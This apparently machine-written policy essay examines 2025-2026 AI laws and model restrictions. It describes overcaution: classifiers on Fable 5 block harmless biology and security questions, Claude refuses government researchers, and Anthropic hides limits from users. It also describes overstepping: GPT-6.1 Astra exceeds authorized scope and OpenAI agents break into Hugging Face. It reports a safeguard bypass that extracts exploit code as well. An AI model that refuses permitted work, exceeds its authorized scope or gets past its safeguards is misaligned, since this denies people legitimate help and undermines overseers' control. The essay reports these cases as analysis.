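The laws motivated by the gravest fears affect ordinary users the least, partly because their drafters chose criteria that only a few companies meet, and partly because governors removed the harshest requirements. But these fears can also lead to stricter bills, such as SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act.

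### How the scope could widen

Only one of the three state laws on frontier models, California's, is in force, and it took effect less than a year ago. The state's first summary of safety incidents isn't due until January 2027. Nobody knows yet how regulators will use their powers, or how many models companies will delay because of these laws.

In SB 53, the California legislature also found that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's amended RAISE Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad authority to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The European Commission can change its computation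 threshold without going through the ordinary legislative process. Hanson's warning about agencies that extend their own reach therefore applies more to New York and the EU than to California.

The revenue test protects small firms better than the computation threshold does. A translation startup with $5 million in revenue will still be exempt from California's heavier duties no matter how many developers eventually cross 10²⁶ FLOP. A supermarket chain that trained a very large model would not be exempt, because the test counts all of a company's revenue, including grocery sales.

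Federal action could narrow or remove the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have already created a national standard in practice, since developers release the same models everywhere, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. If the patchwork becomes expensive, companies will press Congress for one federal law, and Congress would have to decide whether to copy California's exemptions. If a serious accident happened first, Congress could easily decide to leave them out.

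## Limits that users of AI products met in 2025 and 2026

The laws on frontier models have hardly affected ordinary users so far, but an AI product can disappear or start refusing requests without any new law. Companies sometimes hold models back or make them refuse requests on certain subjects, and officials can use powers that Congress granted for other purposes. The table lists the main cases from 2026. Claude Mythos and Claude Fable are Anthropic's most capable models, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

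| Limit | Who decided | How long | Who lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview kept for selected partners | Anthropic | From April 7; a guarded model of the same class went on sale on June 9 | Everyone except about 50 partners, later about 200 |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, for foreign nationals; Anthropic, for everyone else | June 12 to July 1 (Fable 5) | All customers |
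| Fable 5's refusal of biology questions | Anthropic | Nearly all biology until August 7; professional research for longer | Anyone asking about biology, though a weaker model answered |
| GPT-5.6 kept for approved partners | OpenAI, at the White House's request | June 26 to July 9 | Everyone except about 20 organizations |
| GPT-6 Astra's refusal of advanced hacking requests | OpenAI | Since September | Users without special approval |
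| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Planned for October | Nobody, though users missed an upgrade |
| Designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk | Pentagon | Since March 3 | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it |

### Models that companies held back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that could presumably have drafted letters, but Anthropic withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to companies such as Apple and Microsoft so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's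 *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, though repairing them takes longer.

Glasswing is close to the adaptation buffer that Toner recommends. In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call such projects important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies also need help with their defences. Users outside Glasswing waited nine weeks for a model of the same class. OpenAI set a much narrower limit in April. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026), it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to approved users, but this was a specialized security model that hardly anyone would have used for everyday tasks such as writing letters.

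OpenAI set similarly narrow limits on GPT-6 Astra in September. It had rated the model critical for hacking, the highest level on its own scale. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests but helps with other work, and OpenAI planned to give more vetted users a less restricted version.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the scope its users had authorized, according to a September Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. People who fear losing control of a superintelligence worry about this kind of behaviour, but OpenAI had seen it in an existing model, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A company that thought AGI was decades away would also hesitate to sell an agent that exceeded its instructions.

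### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small number of partners. Three days after their release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the letter required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national could use either model, wherever that person lived. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers, including Americans. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

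The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code.

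If Anthropic is right, the government forced a model off the market because of something people could still do with its competitors. But Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* notes that the government had not published the full technical basis for its order. On June 12, officials knew only that somebody had got past the safeguards of a model whose unguarded version was exceptionally good at hacking, and they couldn't yet know how far the bypass went. Reviewing the evidence took about two weeks of joint work.

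The order still has all three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricted access before anyone had shown that an attacker had used the bypass, it burdened customers who had nothing to do with hacking, and the government acted through a private letter. It is also the clearest example of the critics' fourth link, because a firm that used Fable 5 to draft letters lost access along with everyone else. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, advised businesses not to rely on a single model for anything critical. Most users could switch to Anthropic's other models, which kept working, so the suspension was probably more of a nuisance to them than a serious loss.

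Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. As a result, programmers may have found Fable a little less useful when it came back after the order ended.

The stated reasons for the suspension concerned hacking, so an official who thought AGI was impossible could have signed the same letter, although a calmer official might have asked for more testing before signing.

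### The licence that the White House considered

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote before the suspension, when people in Washington were discussing a broader system of control. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that the White House was considering an order to give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see models first without being able to block them. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further the next day, saying that models which could create vulnerabilities should be released once "they’ve been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

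CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that the technology industry and other parts of the White House objected. According to Lawfare, Trump called off a signing ceremony in May about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. The order he signed on June 2 was voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that it provides for a period of government review before release and for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. The order expressly states that it gives no authority to create licensing requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

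Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get permission anyway, using export controls instead. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). He did not object to extensive safety testing, but he disliked "the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI opened the model to the public 13 days after the preview began, once it had government approval, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

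OpenAI could in principle have refused the request, but a competitor had just lost its best model because of a government letter, so the request worked much like a licensing requirement. Kapoor and Narayanan were right to expect that the executive would find it easier to restrict a few companies than to build defences everywhere else. The permanent licensing they feared has not happened so far. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, and the accord that Trump and six companies signed in September was voluntary.

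Belief in AGI explains little of this. The administration generally opposed rules for AI but moved towards them because a model could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities. Hassett gave cyber risk as his reason, and the White House cited security when it approached OpenAI.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Kapoor and Narayanan's other warning sign was the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which followed the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. The Pentagon barred Anthropic's products from its supply chain on March 3, 2026, under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

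Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts and got opposite results. In August a judge in California struck down the designation under one law as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under another law. Both rulings can stand because the laws define a supply chain risk differently. The law in the California case is about sabotage by an adversary, whereas the other covers manipulation by "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

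The appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one government agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The California judge thought it was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), while the appeals court thought the cause was a contract term that Anthropic had refused. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the second explanation on television in November, complaining that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker,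 reproduces his remarks. The nearest thing to a link with AGI came eight months after the designation, when a think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon in court by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier AI, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026).

The government punished a company for limiting its own product, which is nearly the reverse of the chain that critics describe. The designation could still affect everyday uses, because an employee of a defence contractor may have to stop using Claude even for routine paperwork on a Pentagon project. Members of the public kept their access. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). On November 18, the government urged the court to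 refuse, and the request was still pending two days later.

### Harmless requests that the safeguards stopped

Far more people probably ran into refusals. Fable 5 works with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. Because a classifier can't determine a user's intentions, Anthropic sets it to block some requests that are very likely harmless so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and admitted at the launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

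Customers noticed within a day, and *It blocked us at 'hello'* (Claburn, 2026) describes their complaints about refusals of innocuous questions, which had also annoyed security researchers after earlier releases. Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. At 5%, someone who opened three sessions every working day would trigger them about three times a month. Anthropic's figure includes sessions with requests that really were dangerous, so it isn't the rate of wrong refusals. Rates also differ widely between users, since a biologist might trigger the safeguards all day while a translator might never do so.

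Biologists were worst off because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic's tests showed the model could significantly help somebody develop a biological weapon, and that harmless and harmful research often look alike. For example, the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only that step might reasonably flag it as an attempt to make a poison.

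When a classifier blocks a biology question, Fable passes the question to a weaker Claude model, so the person usually still gets an answer. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

On August 7 Anthropic released a better classifier, which in its tests reduced the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches dangerous questions. If so, roughly 85% of the earlier interruptions did little or nothing for safety. They affected everyday users, such as students and people who wanted to understand a lab result or a symptom.

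Security researchers waited until September, when Fable 5.1 began to help people find vulnerabilities, though not exploit them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. This is the company's own figure, and without the starting rate, readers cannot calculate how many harmless requests the classifiers still stop. A 60% reduction would leave 4 of every 100 harmless security questions blocked if the classifiers had previously stopped 10, and 20 if they had stopped 50.

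After these changes, Fable still refused to help professional biologists with virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. Vetting helps university researchers more than amateurs or small companies, which may struggle to prove their good intentions.

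### Everyday use over the same months

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Altman had announced 800 million for ChatGPT in October 2025, so if the two counts are comparable, the number of users grew by half in eleven months. Such growth would be unlikely if draconian limits already prevented people from using AI for ordinary work.

The limits could still have done harm that the figure doesn't measure. A biologist who gets a worse answer still counts as a weekly user, and the strictest refusals were in Anthropic's products, not OpenAI's. Growth might also have been faster without the limits. But they mostly applied to the newest models or to a few subjects, and someone who wanted help with a letter nearly always had another capable model to use.

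### Limits based on abilities and limits based on forecasts

The restrictions on Mythos, Fable 5 and Astra were mostly based on what the models could already do, or what their developers' tests suggested they could do, rather than on a belief about future AGI. The limits were still precautionary, since nobody had used the models to make a biological weapon, but the forecast was about what criminals and hostile states might do with the models.

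A less clear case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with stricter safeguards against helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them, but said it could no longer rule this out. A company can therefore impose a limit before it has measured a dangerous ability. But the doubt was about an existing model, and Anthropic could reduce it by testing.

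Fable 5's limits on help with developing frontier AI models are the most likely exception. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic at first hid these limits from users and made them visible after researchers protested. The company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Concerns about hacking or biology don't explain these limits. A developer might impose them because it fears AI that speeds up its own improvement, or because it doesn't want to help its competitors. If the motive was the first, a belief about where AI is heading did limit what customers could do. The limits affected people who build AI models, but not everyday uses such as a clerk writing letters.

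Belief in powerful future AI may also have had an earlier, indirect effect. Partly because they expected AI to become much more dangerous, Anthropic and OpenAI had listed the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards before their models had those abilities. A company without that expectation might have tested less and released Mythos to everybody in April. If so, that expectation helps explain why the limits came so early, though the models' abilities determined what the limits covered.
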